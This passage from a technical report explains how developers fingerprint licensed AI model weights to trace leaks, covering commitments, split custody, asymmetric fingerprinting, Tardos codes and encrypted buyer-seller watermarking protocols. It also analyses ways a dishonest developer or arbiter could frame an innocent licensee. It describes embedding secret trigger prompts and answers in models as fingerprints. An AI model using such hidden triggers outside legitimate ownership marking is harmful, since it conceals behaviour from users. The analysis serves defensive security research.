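| Only a secret seed | 32 bytes | Regenerate the fingerprint from the seed, then embed it |

A seed is a short random number that a program expands into a much longer sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the developer can recalculate firm 17's fingerprint instead of storing a list. A seed is easy to lock inside a secure device. But anyone who steals it can regenerate all 200 fingerprints, and a 32-byte seed is much easier to smuggle out than a 14-gigabyte file.

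The developer can't delete the fingerprints and the seed, because the tracer needs something to compare with the leaked copy. The developer could store only hashes of the fingerprints, as websites do with passwords, but a hash can confirm only an exact match. Even if the tracer misread each bit 2% of the time, it would read all 128 bits of a fingerprint correctly in only about 8% of cases. With symmetric fingerprinting, the information that lets a developer trace altered copies also lets it forge a recipient's copy.

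### Why deleting the copies is not enough

Even if the developer deletes firm 17's copy after delivering it, an insider can make another from the base model and the fingerprint. This takes only seconds with the ready-made packages that Liu and his co-authors designed. *FPEdit* reports embedding ten secret prompts and answers in LLaMA2-7B in under two minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. Xu, Han and Xing needed less than 30 minutes per model, on hardware no more powerful than a single consumer graphics card. This speed helps an honest developer with many recipients, but it also makes a deleted copy easy to replace.

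*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) removes the need for separate training. The developer trains a generator once to convert written descriptions of fingerprints into changes to the model's weights. Each description contains a secret trigger and the output it should produce, such as a user's ID. An employee with access to the generator and the base model could recreate firm 17's fingerprint from its description alone.

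The records for Chain & Hash are also enough to embed a fingerprint again. According to *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024), they consist of the secret questions, the list of possible responses and the hash function.

*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes how outside researchers reproduced the method to compare it with their own. The official release lacked some files, so the researchers rebuilt the missing ones from the published rules. They wrote ten questions and generated 1,920 training examples from them. The three models they marked gave seven, nine and eight of the ten expected answers, and two are enough to establish a match. The researchers did not copy an existing fingerprint, but a developer with its own complete records would have an easier task than they did.

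Deleting the developer's copy may still give an innocent recipient some protection. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a replacement copy would carry the same fingerprint but differ slightly in its other weights. If firm 17 still had its original file, an examiner could check whether those weights matched the leaked model's. Heavy retraining might obscure the difference, and the licence might have required firm 17 to delete its file. The check would also fail if the developer could reproduce the original exactly, by repeating every random choice or by adding the same ready-made packages to the same base model.

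### Sealing the registry with a commitment

A commitment is a sealed record that its maker can later open but can't change. In *Secure Watermarking for Multimedia Content Protection* (2013), Bianchi and Piva compare it to a locked box. Alice puts a value in the box and gives the box to Bob. He can't see the value until she helps him open the box, and she can't change it while he has the box.

The developer could make such a record for firm 17 by calculating

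C = H(firm 17's name, fingerprint, r)

H is a cryptographic hash function and r is a long random number that helps keep the fingerprint hidden. The developer gives C to an arbiter before any leak. To open the commitment later, the developer reveals the fingerprint and r, and the arbiter recalculates C. Finding a different fingerprint that gives the same C is computationally infeasible.

Without a commitment, a developer that found a copy with firm 52's fingerprint could edit the registry to assign that fingerprint to firm 17. It could even read meaningless bits from an unrelated model and enter them as firm 17's fingerprint. A commitment made in advance prevents both.

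ZK-Trace uses such commitments, but Karim and colleagues concede that a tracer who knows the original fingerprint can embed it again. They say a judge can clear an accused recipient if the fingerprint doesn't match the commitment or the statistical certificate fails. But a replacement copy with firm 17's real fingerprint could pass both checks.

A commitment also doesn't show which copy firm 17 received. The developer could accidentally or deliberately swap the copies meant for firms 17 and 52. If firm 52 then leaked the copy it received, the tracer would accuse firm 17. Karim and colleagues say that proving who received which copy would require a signed delivery receipt and an authenticated setup, and that a random number supplied by the recipient would not be enough.

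Somebody also has to hold the commitments and judge disputes. *FIT-Print* gives this role to a trusted verifier but notes that there are no mature legal provisions for it. Until there are, the developer and firm 17 could name an arbiter in their contract.

### Dividing the power to make copies

Some person or machine has to combine the base model with firm 17's fingerprint. Organisational safeguards can limit who is able to do this, but firm 17 still has to trust somebody.

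| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Whom firm 17 still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Split custody | One employee making a copy alone | Most of the keyholders, and whoever runs the marking machine |
| Independent marking service | The developer making a copy without help | The marking service |
| Hardware that releases a copy once | Staff keeping or remaking the marked copy | The chip maker, the authors of the code and people with physical access |
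| Signed receipts | Disputes about which file firm 17 received | The developer |
| Outside audit | Hiding archives or extra copies | The auditor, and the developer to disclose all its systems |

With split custody, the developer could divide the seed into five parts so that any three are enough to rebuild it but two reveal nothing. If each keyholder had an independent 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 1 in 13,000. But five employees of the same company are not independent, because one manager could give orders to all of them. Giving three parts to outsiders would prevent the company from rebuilding the seed alone. The complete seed would still have to exist briefly when the machine makes or traces copies, and whoever controls that machine might save it.

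An independent marking service could receive the base model, add the fingerprints and deliver the copies without showing them to the developer. It would also have to do the tracing and keep the fingerprints secret afterwards. But the service could then frame firm 17 itself or help the developer do so. Poh and Martin found this risk in two protocols that were supposed to prevent such a conspiracy. In these protocols, an authority handled the buyer's watermark during each purchase, so it could save the watermark and pass it to the seller. Poh and Martin stress that a protocol should state from the start whether it requires full trust in a third party.

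Bianchi and Piva add that trusted third parties are difficult to set up and can become a bottleneck. Each additional company that handles the copies is also a possible source of a leak. *An Effective and Secure Watermarking Protocol* criticises an earlier design that gave a distributor access to a reseller's copy. A malicious distributor could sell that copy illegally, and the reseller could not prove its innocence.

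Secure hardware could replace some of this trust in people. A protected processor would generate firm 17's fingerprint, embed it in the model, encrypt the copy so that only firm 17 could read it, and release it only once. The processor would also have to do the tracing, because staff who learned the fingerprint could embed it elsewhere. The record of past releases would have to survive restarts and restored backups. Otherwise, an administrator could reset the machine and obtain a second copy. Firm 17 would also need proof that the machine had used the firm's own encryption key. The limitations of secure hardware RAND described in 2024, including poor protection against physical attacks, matter more here because the developer may own the building where the machine runs.

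A delivery receipt also guards against accidental or deliberate swaps if both the developer and firm 17 sign it. The developer could add a signed statement that it has deleted its own copy. If investigators later found that copy in an archive, firm 17 would have evidence that the statement was false, but the statement would not have stopped anyone from using the copy.

An outside auditor can check whether the developer deleted the marked copies and who had access to the fingerprints. The audit is more useful before a leak, since a developer under suspicion has a reason to destroy evidence. The auditor can inspect only the systems it knows about, and it may hesitate to criticise a developer that pays its fees. If the logs recorded two runs of the marking program for firm 17, the firm would have good grounds to challenge the accusation. A record of only one run would help the developer less,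 because someone could have run the program again on another machine.

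## Fingerprinting in which the developer never knows the mark

Audits, receipts and secure hardware restrict who can make a second copy with firm 17's fingerprint. Asymmetric fingerprinting, which Birgit Pfitzmann and Matthias Schunter introduced in 1996, aims to stop the developer from making one at all. Firm 17 contributes a secret to its fingerprint, and only firm 17 receives the finished copy. If the protocol works, the developer can learn the secret only by finding that copy outside the firm.

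### From key generation to trial

*Anticollusion solutions for asymmetric fingerprinting protocols based on client side embedding* (Bianchi, Piva and Shullani, 2015) outlines how such protocols usually work. With the form of evidence Pfitzmann and Waidner describe, firm 17's purchase would go as follows.

1. For key generation, firm 17 creates a private key for signing documents and a public key that lets anyone check its signatures. The developer and the arbiter confirm that the public key belongs to firm 17.
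2. For the joint marking, firm 17 picks a long random secret s, calculates its hash H(s), and signs the hash along with a text describing the purchase. The two sides then run a protocol that puts s into the model. The developer never sees s, and firm 17 never sees the unmarked model. Firm 17 ends up with the marked copy, and the developer with the signed hash.
3. To identify a leaked copy, the developer reads s from it, calculates the hash and looks for a match among its signed records.
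4. At the trial, the developer gives the arbiter s and the signed record. The arbiter checks the signature and recalculates the hash.

This evidence can convince a third party because the developer could not have made it alone. Before the leak, the developer had only H(s), and its chance of guessing a 128-bit secret was about 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-repudiation* (Pfitzmann and Sadeghi, 2000) compares the proof to a signature on the statement "I redistributed". The comparison overstates the proof in one respect, because a thief who publishes firm 17's copy gives the developer the same proof against the firm.

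A hash can't confirm a near match, so the developer has to recover s exactly. The fingerprint therefore has to carry s in an error-correcting code, which adds bits that let the developer correct errors.

### Marking a copy without seeing the result

*Lime* (Backes, Grimm and Kate, 2014) describes a way for the sender and recipient to mark a file jointly. The sender splits the file into n parts and makes two versions of each, one marked 0 and one marked 1. The recipient gets one version of each part by oblivious transfer, a protocol that gives the recipient only the version it chooses and hides that choice from the sender. The recipient's n choices become its fingerprint. To frame the recipient, the sender would have to guess all n choices, and the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 2ⁿ.

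In earlier protocols of this kind, a dishonest sender could offer the same version twice, and the recipient, who can't read the marks, would not notice. The sender would then know which version the recipient had received. Backes and colleagues have the sender attach a signed label to each version, stating whether it is 0 or 1. The recipient can read the labels, and in a dispute it is accountable only for the labels it holds. A sender who attaches a false label gains nothing and may be unable to prove a real leak.

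The protection weakens when the arbiter accepts an imperfect match. With n parts, allowing one to be wrong makes a successful guess n + 1 times as likely. If there are 128 parts and the arbiter allows 32 to be wrong, the sender's chance of guessing successfully rises to 1 in 156 million, the same as the chance that a random 128-bit fingerprint matches by accident. The developer can compensate by using more parts.

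Backes and colleagues tested the method on images and considered delays of a few seconds acceptable. Strong marks made the borders between parts visible. Model weights could be harder to divide, because the weights in one part have to work with those in all the others. The developer also couldn't test the exact combination that firm 17 received.

In *An Asymmetric Traceability Scheme for Copyright Protection Without Trust Assumptions*, Magkos, Kotzanikolaou and Chrissikopoulos accept much weaker protection in a system that traces decryption keys. The supplier offers each user two keys by oblivious transfer, so it has a one in two chance of framing someone by guessing. A version with N keys lowers this to one in N. They expect the consequences of a failed accusation to deter the supplier, but a developer trying to hide its own breach might accept those odds, and an arbiter who knew them could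 hardly treat a match as proof.

### What each side is guaranteed

Pfitzmann and Waidner's definition guarantees the developer two things if up to a stated number of recipients collude and release a copy close enough to the original for the developer to feel cheated. The developer will identify at least one colluder and will win a trial before any honest arbiter.

A recipient that follows the protocol and keeps the results secret, including the marked copy itself, is guaranteed that no honest arbiter will find it guilty, whatever everyone else does. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi point out that this protection has to hold even if more recipients collude than the developer planned for. Both guarantees allow for a negligible chance that someone guesses a secret or breaks the cryptography.

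The signed text ties each proof to one purchase. If firm 17 licensed two versions of a model and was allowed to pass the older one to a subsidiary, evidence from the older version could not support an accusation about the newer one.

### Trials with and without the accused

When the developer holds s and a signed hash, it can convince an arbiter without firm 17's help. Pfitzmann and Waidner call this a two-party trial. In a three-party trial the accused has to take part, usually by revealing secrets that the arbiter compares with the leaked copy. *Lime* works this way, because the recipient has to show the labels it received.

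A three-party trial requires an innocent firm to store its secrets for as long as anyone might leak the model, though it seems fairer to the accused. Pfitzmann and Waidner mention buyers who forget a password or die without passing it on, and Pfitzmann and Sadeghi add companies that dissolve without leaving the information to their successors. In *Lime*, the auditor treats a recipient that can't produce valid labels as a suspect, so firm 17 could lose its defence in a server failure. If the auditor cleared anyone whose labels were missing, a guilty firm could delete its labels to avoid blame.

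The accused may also have to disclose a little more of its secret in each trial, which is risky if the developer keeps making accusations. Two-party trials avoid these problems, but Pfitzmann and Waidner expect that a real court would still notify the buyer and consider whether someone stole the copy.

### Larger coalitions and anonymous buyers

When several recipients combine their copies, the recovered mark mixes their secrets, and the developer may not be able to decode any of them. One solution is to let the developer know half of each fingerprint. The developer uses these halves to decide whom to accuse, and the accused recipient then reveals its secret half so the arbiter can compare it with the leaked copy.

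Pfitzmann and Waidner make a two-party trial possible by splitting both halves of the fingerprint into small pieces and binding each known piece to a secret one, so that colluders have to take the two together. The developer uses the known pieces to pick a suspect, discards every pair whose known piece doesn't fit that suspect, and fills the gaps in the secret with an error-correcting code. With 200 recipients, coalitions of three, a 128-bit secret and error limits of about 1 in 1,000, their formulas give fingerprints of about 5 × 10²² bits each, or 7 trillion bits for every weight in a model with 7 billion weights. Pfitzmann and Waidner regard their constructions mainly as proofs that such schemes can exist.

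The same paper lets buyers stay anonymous unless they leak. A buyer registers with a centre, such as its bank, and receives a certificate for a pseudonym. The marked copy contains a signature under that pseudonym, which the merchant can use after a leak to have the centre identify the buyer. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi build a more efficient version from digital cash that reveals its owner if they spend the same coin twice. The purchase uses the coin once, and the copy hides the response that would complete a second payment. A developer that vets its licensees would have little use for this anonymity.

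### Why Tardos codes are hard to fit in

Tardos codes are far shorter, but they conflict with letting firm 17 choose its own secret, because the bits have to follow biases that the developer keeps hidden from recipients. If firm 17 flipped a fair coin for every bit instead, innocent recipients' scores would no longer average zero. At a position with a bias of 0.1 where the leaked copy has a 1, the firm would gain 3 points half the time and lose a third of a point the other half, for an average gain of 1.33.

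A dishonest developer who controls the biases can also change a recipient's score by lying about them, because the score depends on the biases as well as the fingerprint. Charpentier and colleagues showed in 2010 that a developer can accuse a chosen recipient this way without forging a copy.

### Accusing firm 17 by redrawing the biases

Suppose three other firms leak a copy with a 1,000-bit fingerprint, and the developer wants to blame firm 17. An outside company's software reads the fingerprint, so the developer can't alter that result. Instead, the developer picks a position at random, replaces the bias there with a new one drawn from the same distribution, and recalculates firm 17's score. It repeats this at other positions until the score passes the threshold.

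The attack works because innocent fingerprints agree with the leaked word more often than not, and on three quarters of the positions after an interleaving attack. The true biases give the mismatches enough weight to cancel out the matches. A newly drawn bias has no connection with how common the bit really was, so matches and mismatches carry equal weight. With Tardos's cutoff for three colluders, t = 1/900, a match at a redrawn position is worth on average

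Δ = (1/π) ln((1 − t)/t) ≈ 2.16 points

and a mismatch costs the same amount. Each redrawn bias therefore adds an average of

3/4 × 2.16 − 1/4 × 2.16 = 1.08 points

The three colluders average about 212 points each. To give firm 17 the same score, the developer has to redraw about 196 of the 1,000 biases, or 20%. Charpentier and colleagues simulated this for ten randomly selected innocent recipients, whose scores passed the colluders' original scores after 20–30% of the biases had changed.

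The arbiter can't detect the fraud by examining the biases, since the new ones come from the correct distribution. The arbiter could ask for everyone's fingerprints and test whether they fit the biases, but the developer could fabricate new bits for the other firms at the altered positions and keep firm 17's real ones. To expose this, the arbiter would have to inspect another innocent firm's actual copy, which Charpentier and colleagues call "somewhat odd".

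Keeping firm 17's fingerprint secret would not prevent the attack, because redrawing the biases at random raises the firm's score on average, whatever the fingerprint's bits are. Committing to the biases before any leak would prevent it, but a developer that knew firm 17's fingerprint could still embed it in another copy. Charpentier and colleagues therefore designed a protocol that fixes the biases and also hides the fingerprint from the developer.

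### Drawing each bit blindly

The protocol resembles drawing cards. For each position, the developer prepares a deck of about 100 face-down cards. If the bias is 0.1, ten cards have a 1 and the other 90 have a 0. Firm 17 draws one card from each deck without the developer seeing which. The resulting bits follow the right biases, without revealing the bits to the developer or the biases to firm 17.

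In practice the cards are encrypted files, each with its own key. The developer publishes them in a directory where nobody can change or delete an entry. All recipients draw from the same decks, and the developer can't alter a bias after a leak.

Firm 17 then needs the key to one card in each deck. The developer puts its own lock on every key and offers the locked keys in shuffled order. Firm 17 chooses one, adds a second lock and sends it back. The developer removes its lock without being able to tell which key it is handling, and firm 17 removes the other. This requires encryption in which the two locks can come off in either order. The developer shuffles the keys differently for each firm, so colluders can't tell one another where to find the 1s.

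A separate protocol embeds the chosen bits while they are still encrypted. A dishonest firm might submit different bits at this stage, so the developer needs a way to check that the bits match.

### Revealing part of the fingerprint

If the developer knew nothing about the fingerprints, it couldn't tell which of 200 firms to bring before the arbiter. Each firm therefore reveals an agreed number of its bits. The card draw now runs in reverse. Firm 17 offers the records of all its choices, and the developer selects some of them without the firm learning which. The developer selects the same positions for every firm. Because the firms don't know these positions, colluders can't concentrate their changes there.

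The developer can also use these bits to check what the firms submit for embedding. Suppose three colluders all drew a 1 at some position. If one of them submits a 0, their copies will differ there, and they can change the bit later. On average, three firms have the same bit at 62.5% of positions. To make their copies differ at all of those positions, each firm would have to lie about roughly a fifth of its bits, if they split the lies equally. If the developer checked ten random bits from each firm, all three would escape detection about once in 1,100 attempts. However, a firm learns from each check that the developer knows its bit at that position.

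When a leaked copy appears, the developer scores every firm on the revealed bits and sends the arbiter a list of suspects. The arbiter checks the calculation and opens the published cards to find the true biases. Each suspect has to take part in the trial, because the arbiter needs its keys to see which cards it drew.

Charpentier and colleagues describe a final score based on the whole fingerprint, but in their argument for security against a dishonest developer, the arbiter ignores the revealed part. Counting that part could get an innocent recipient accused. Suppose 542 bits are revealed and 542 stay hidden. If a developer embedded firm 17's revealed bits in a forged copy, those bits alone would give the firm about 345 points, well above the threshold of about 163 for the full 1,084 bits. Firm 17's hidden bits would add nothing on average.

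An arbiter who can't rule out a dishonest developer should therefore count only the hidden bits as evidence. The protocol roughly doubles the length of the code, because the revealed part has to be long enough to find suspects and the hidden part long enough to support an accusation.

### How a developer could still frame a recipient

The arbiter remains a weak point. Charpentier and colleagues say that every asymmetric scheme they know needs a trusted third party when someone makes an accusation. In their protocol, the suspect gives the arbiter the keys to its whole fingerprint. A corrupt arbiter could pass those keys to the developer, which could then plant a forged copy and accuse the suspect before a different, honest arbiter. *Collusion-resistant and privacy-preserving P2P multimedia distribution based on recombined fingerprinting* (2017) also lists collusion between the merchant and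 the tracing authority as a possible way to frame an innocent buyer.

An innocent firm suspected by chance would take this risk just by clearing its name. The firm would be safer if the developer replaced the firm's copy and fingerprint after the trial, and if the arbiter stopped accepting the old fingerprint as evidence. With a signed hash and a two-party trial, an innocent firm does not have to reveal anything, and any other arbiter can check a corrupt ruling against the same evidence.

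But that kind of evidence has a weakness, because the secret s is the proof. If a thief stole s from firm 17's computers and gave it to the developer, the developer could win the trial even if no weights had leaked. Firm 17 can reduce this risk by erasing s once it has its copy of the model, since it will not need s at a two-party trial. But in a three-party trial it may need its secrets to defend itself, so it has to store them and risk their theft.

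Theft of firm 17's signing key would be more damaging. The developer could then run both sides of the marking protocol, choose s itself and make a copy that appeared to be firm 17's. To contest the attribution, the firm would need evidence that it never made the purchase, such as an independent log of its transactions.

The developer might also obtain the real marked copy after the sale. Firm 17 could send it back for repair, store it on the developer's cloud service, or give the developer's engineers access to its servers. An intruder could steal it and sell it to the developer. In each case the developer could publish the copy and use the fingerprint as proof against firm 17. Pfitzmann and Waidner's guarantee doesn't cover this because it requires the buyer to keep the copy secret, so firm 17 would have to protect the weights from the developer as carefully as from strangers.

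### The cost of private copies

These protocols can take far more bandwidth and computing power than sending an ordinary file. *PSUM* (2017) describes all the asymmetric schemes it reviews this way, and accepts a trusted third party in exchange for a practical system. In *Lime*, the sender transmits both encrypted versions of every part, so a 14-gigabyte model would require sending at least 28 gigabytes to each recipient.

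*Communication Optimal Tardos-based Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (Kiayias, Leonardos and colleagues, 2015) measures this overhead by the communication rate, the size of the file divided by the total data sent. *Lime*'s rate is below one half. The 2015 scheme uses a Tardos code and a form of oblivious transfer that sends less data, which brings the rate arbitrarily close to 1 for large enough files. At a rate of 0.95, sending the 14-gigabyte model would take 14.7 gigabytes.

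Their security proof also covers participants who abandon the protocol midway and accusers who withdraw an accusation, two cases they say earlier work on asymmetric fingerprinting overlooked. Withdrawn accusations could be dangerous in a three-party trial. If firm 17 had to show its secrets to the developer, the developer could drop the case before a ruling and use those secrets to forge a copy.

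Bianchi and colleagues reduce the server's work by sending everyone the same encrypted file. The server hides each value by adding secret numbers to it. Each recipient's decryption key removes those numbers but leaves a small difference, which forms the mark, so the asymmetric protocol has to personalise only the key. A developer supplying 200 firms could put one 14-gigabyte file on a download server instead of preparing 200 separately encrypted models.

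The system was designed for multimedia, and its designers tried two ways of making it resist collusion. The first used Tardos codes. They put the practical length of these codes at around a million bits, enough to resist coalitions of roughly a hundred recipients. The second gave each recipient an ordinary random fingerprint and spread it through the file in a different random pattern. The second method worked better across several settings and types of attack. To use either method on a model, a developer would have to find out how much the weights can change before the model's answers get worse.

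## Buyer-seller watermarking protocols

Buyer-seller watermarking protocols let a developer put a recipient's mark into a model without seeing the mark or the finished copy, by keeping the mark encrypted throughout. They are a form of asymmetric fingerprinting and were designed for images, music and video.

### Adding numbers without decrypting them

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted. Bianchi and Piva describe protocols based on the Paillier cryptosystem, in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

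D[E(a) × E(b)] = a + b

Anyone can encrypt with firm 17's public key (E), but only firm 17 can decrypt with its private key (D).

Suppose firm 17's public key is 15, which is far too small to be secure. Then 53 is one encryption of 3, and 223 is one encryption of 4. The developer multiplies 53 by 223, divides by 225 (15 squared) and keeps the remainder, 119. Firm 17 decrypts 119 and gets 7, so the developer has added 3 and 4 without needing to know either number.

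The developer can also multiply an encrypted number by a number it knows. For example, 53 is an encryption of 3. Squaring 53 and dividing by 225 leaves a remainder of 109, which decrypts to 6. The developer can't multiply two encrypted numbers together, which rules out many ways of marking a model.

Encryption includes a random choice, so every number has many possible encryptions. For example, 154 also decrypts to 3. Without this randomness, a developer could find a mark made of +1s and −1s by encrypting both values and checking which one matched each encrypted element.

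### Memon and Wong's protocol

Memon and Wong's 2001 protocol adds a third party, the watermark certification authority, or certifier. A purchase goes as follows.

1. Firm 17 sends its public key to the certifier and asks for a mark.
2. The certifier draws a random mark W, encrypts each element with firm 17's key, signs the encrypted list and sends it to the firm. The signature confirms that the list contains a properly made mark.
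3. Firm 17 sends the developer the encrypted mark, the signature, its certified public key and a description of the product it wants.
4. The developer checks the signature and adds a mark of its own, V, so that it can look up the sale later. It puts the encrypted elements of W into a secret order, encrypts the product with firm 17's key, and adds the reordered mark to the encrypted product.
5. The developer sends the result to firm 17, which decrypts it. The developer keeps V, the secret order, the encrypted mark and the signature.

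The table follows four model weights through steps 2 to 5, leaving out V. The weights are scaled up to whole numbers because Paillier encryption works only on integers.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from the certifier | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Mark in the developer's order | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Original weights | 500 | 320 | 410 | 275 |
| Firm 17's weights | 499 | 321 | 411 | 274 |

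The developer knows the original weights and how it reordered the mark, but it sees the mark only in encrypted form, so it can't work out firm 17's copy. Firm 17 can decrypt the mark it received from the certifier. If the developer had not reordered the mark, the firm could subtract it from its copy and recover the original weights.

This example inserts the mark by addition, as many later protocols do. Memon and Wong used the RSA cryptosystem, in which multiplying encrypted numbers also multiplies the original numbers.

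The certifier draws the mark because firm 17 might cheat by submitting one that is easy to remove, an attack that Poh and Martin describe. The simplest such mark would be a list of zeros, which leaves the product unmarked. The developer can't recognise the zeros because the mark is encrypted.

When a copy leaks, the developer reads V from it to identify the sale, then gives the arbiter the leaked copy, the secret order and the signed encrypted mark. Firm 17 must then reveal W to the arbiter, who rearranges W in the developer's secret order and checks whether the leaked copy contains the result. The developer could not have made this evidence alone, because it never knew W.

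### Planting a mark in another product

The certifier's signature shows that W belongs to firm 17, but not which product W was for. In 2004 Lei, Yu, Tsai and Chan called this the unbinding problem. Suppose firm 17 licenses a small model and a large one, and the small one leaks. The developer can read W from the leaked copy, add it to the large model, and accuse the firm of leaking both.

*On the Importance of One-Time Key Pairs in Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols* (Williams, Treharne and Ho) calls this reactive unbinding, because the developer waits for a leak before forging anything. In pre-emptive unbinding, the developer prepares during the sale. When firm 17 buys the small model, the developer ignores the new mark and reuses the one from the large model, and the firm can't tell. If the small model leaks, the developer reads the old mark from it, adds that mark to the large model, and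 presents the genuine records of the large model's sale.

Both attacks need a leak, but firm 17 doesn't have to be responsible for it. If a thief stole the small model and posted it, the developer could use the theft to claim the much greater damages for the large one.

### Binding a mark to one sale

Lei and his co-authors prevent both attacks by tying each mark to a signed agreement and a new key.

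1. Firm 17 creates a key pair for this purchase only. It signs an agreement naming the product and sends it to the developer with a certificate for the new public key.
2. The developer forwards the agreement and certificate to the certifier, along with some characteristics of the product.
3. The certifier draws a new mark and encrypts it with the one-time key. It signs a single message containing the encrypted mark, the one-time key and firm 17's signed agreement. It also encrypts the mark with its own key in case of a dispute.
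4. The developer adds the encrypted mark to the product and sends the result to firm 17.

The signed message stops reactive unbinding. If the developer plants the small model's mark in the large model, the only agreement it can show for that mark names the small model.

The one-time key stops pre-emptive unbinding. The developer still has the encrypted mark from the first sale but can't combine it with a product encrypted under a different key.

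The certifier receives only a description of the product because anyone who has both the mark and the product can forge evidence. For a model, the description could include how many weights will carry the mark and how large those weights usually are. Firm 17 deals only with the developer during the sale, but the certifier must be available for every purchase.

Hu and Zhang's 2009 protocol shows why the one-time key matters. To make repeat purchases faster, it let a buyer collect many certified marks at once under the same key. The buyer signed an agreement linking each mark to a product, which prevented reactive unbinding. But Williams and colleagues showed that the seller could still reuse an old mark in a later sale, because the key had not changed.

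Williams and colleagues advise against relying on the buyer to use a new key each time. A firm that planned to leak a model might deliberately reuse a key so that it could later accuse the developer of transplanting the mark. The developer therefore has to reject repeated keys and be able to prove that it did. Williams and colleagues worried that these checks would be burdensome for a large online shop, but a developer with 200 licensees could do them easily.

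### A certifier that helps the developer

Lei and his co-authors' protocol still depends on an honest certifier. The certifier generates W, and if it gives W to the developer, the developer can make firm 17's copy. Choi, Sakurai and Park (2003), in *Does It Need Trusted Third Party?*, call this a conspiracy attack. They point out that Memon and Wong's protocol protects buyers only if the certifier is honest and keeps no record of the marks.

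Choi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the certifier offer several encrypted marks. Firm 17 picks one through the two-lock exchange that Charpentier and colleagues later used for drawing bits, so in theory the certifier doesn't learn which mark the firm picked.

*Cryptanalysis of Two Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols* (Goi, Phan and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways to break this design. The buyer has to return part of the message unchanged so that the certifier can remove its lock. If the certifier used a different random number for each mark, it can match that part to one of the messages it sent. According to Goi and colleagues, the protocol avoided this by reusing one number, but the reuse let the buyer work out all the marks on offer.

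Their other attack would succeed even with perfect encryption. Firm 17 has to give the developer its encrypted mark to complete the purchase. The developer can pass that encrypted mark to the certifier, which made it and can look up the original in its list without firm 17's private key.

Goi and colleagues concluded that the buyer should generate the mark, which brings back the risk that the mark will be easy to remove. Poh and Martin note that a buyer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its mark is sound without revealing it, but other researchers had criticised such schemes as too complex. In the protocol by Deng and colleagues, the buyer and the seller each contribute a secret mark, and the seller adds the two under encryption. The buyer must also supply an encrypted copy of its one-time private key, which a certificate authority can decrypt in a dispute. A dishonest authority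 could use that key to decrypt the buyer's marked copy for the seller.

A developer and firm 17 could reduce this risk by using two certifiers. Each would generate its own mark, and the developer would add both to the encrypted model. The developer would then need help from both certifiers to forge the firm's copy.

### Disputes without the buyer's help

Memon and Wong's protocol requires a three-party trial, and the arbiter treats a buyer's refusal to take part as an admission of guilt. Lei et al.'s protocol doesn't need the buyer to take part because the certifier reveals the mark, but the certifier then has to keep operating for as long as someone might leak the model.

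*Watermarking protocol of secure verification* (Zhang, Kou and colleagues, 2007) describes a way to identify the buyer's mark after a leak without help from the buyer or the certifier. At the sale, the certifier also encrypts the whole mark, W, with RSA under another of the buyer's public keys and signs the result. After a leak, the developer reads the mark from the leaked copy, undoes the secret reordering and encrypts the result with the same key. If this exactly matches the encrypted mark in the sales record, the developer has found W. The arbiter repeats the encryption to check the match, but never learns the secret order, so it can't use W to remove the mark from the leaked copy and resell it.

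The match must be exact, as with a hash. Zhang and colleagues suggest marks of about 512 bits so that the developer can't find W by guessing. If the tracer had an independent 2% chance of misreading each bit, it would recover the whole mark about once in 31,000 attempts.

Repeating each bit solves this problem but makes the mark larger. Deng and colleagues put every bit into an image 75 times and take the majority. If a model's mark used the same repetition and the tracer misread each copy 20% of the time, independently, the chance of getting any of the 512 bits wrong would be less than 1 in 50,000. The mark would occupy 38,400 values in the model.

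The arbiter in this protocol accepts the developer's knowledge of W as proof that the developer found a marked copy, and doesn't check the leaked copy for the mark. A developer that got W from a dishonest certifier could therefore win its case even if nothing had leaked.

Protocols that don't require the buyer to take part in a dispute can also help a guilty buyer escape. In two protocols by Ibrahim and colleagues, the buyer gives the seller a sealed copy of its mark, which an authority opens if there is a dispute. Poh and Martin showed that a dishonest buyer could seal one mark and have the seller embed another. During the sale, the authority was supposed to open the sealed mark, encrypt it with the buyer's key and return it to the seller, who would compare it with the encrypted mark to be embedded. But the buyer could intercept the seller's message to the authority and replace the sealed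 mark with one that would match. In a later dispute, the arbiter would search the leaked copy for the wrong mark and clear the buyer. Authenticating the messages between the seller and the authority would prevent this substitution.

### The cost of encrypting a model

At a commonly used key size, one Paillier ciphertext takes 512 bytes, while a model weight usually takes two. The table shows how much data the developer would send to each recipient of a model with 8 billion weights, which is normally a 16-gigabyte file.

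| What the developer encrypts | Ciphertexts | Encrypted data |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight separately | 8 billion | 4.1 terabytes |
| Every weight, 64 to a ciphertext | 125 million | 64 gigabytes |
| 1 million weights, most of them unmarked | 1 million | 512 megabytes |
| Only 4,800 marked weights | 4,800 | 2.5 megabytes |

Encrypting every weight separately for 200 firms would produce about 820 terabytes. Bianchi and Piva describe a way to pack several values into one ciphertext and mark them all at once. Each ciphertext can hold 2,048 bits of data, or 64 weights of 32 bits each, which reduces the encrypted model to four times the size of the unencrypted file.

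Computing time may be a bigger problem than file size. Bianchi and Piva cite a 2009 test in which marking an encrypted image of about a million pixels took two minutes on an ordinary computer. If each weight took as long as a pixel, 8 billion weights would take more than ten days per recipient, while 4,800 would take about half a second. Modern hardware is faster, but the whole model would still take over a million times as long as the 4,800 weights.

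The developer can avoid most of this work by encrypting only the weights that carry the mark and sending the rest normally. Karim and colleagues, for example, used 4,800 scaling factors to carry a fingerprint in a small image classifier. They did not encrypt these factors, but 4,800 encrypted values would be easy to send to any number of licensees.

If the developer encrypts only the marked weights, firm 17 can see which ones they are and could overwrite them. The developer can hide them by also encrypting many unmarked weights, which is why the table includes a million. It can also spread each bit of the mark over many weights in a secret pattern. The firm would then know which weights to damage but not which combination of them the tracer reads, so it might have to harm the model to be sure of erasing the mark.

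### Why added marks work and trained marks don't

Paillier encryption is suitable when the developer can write each marked weight in the form

marked weight = known number + secret bit × known number

This formula covers adding or subtracting a small amount and spreading a single bit over many weights in a known pattern. Bianchi and Piva show that it also covers image methods that adjust the mark to the original values, because the seller knows those values.

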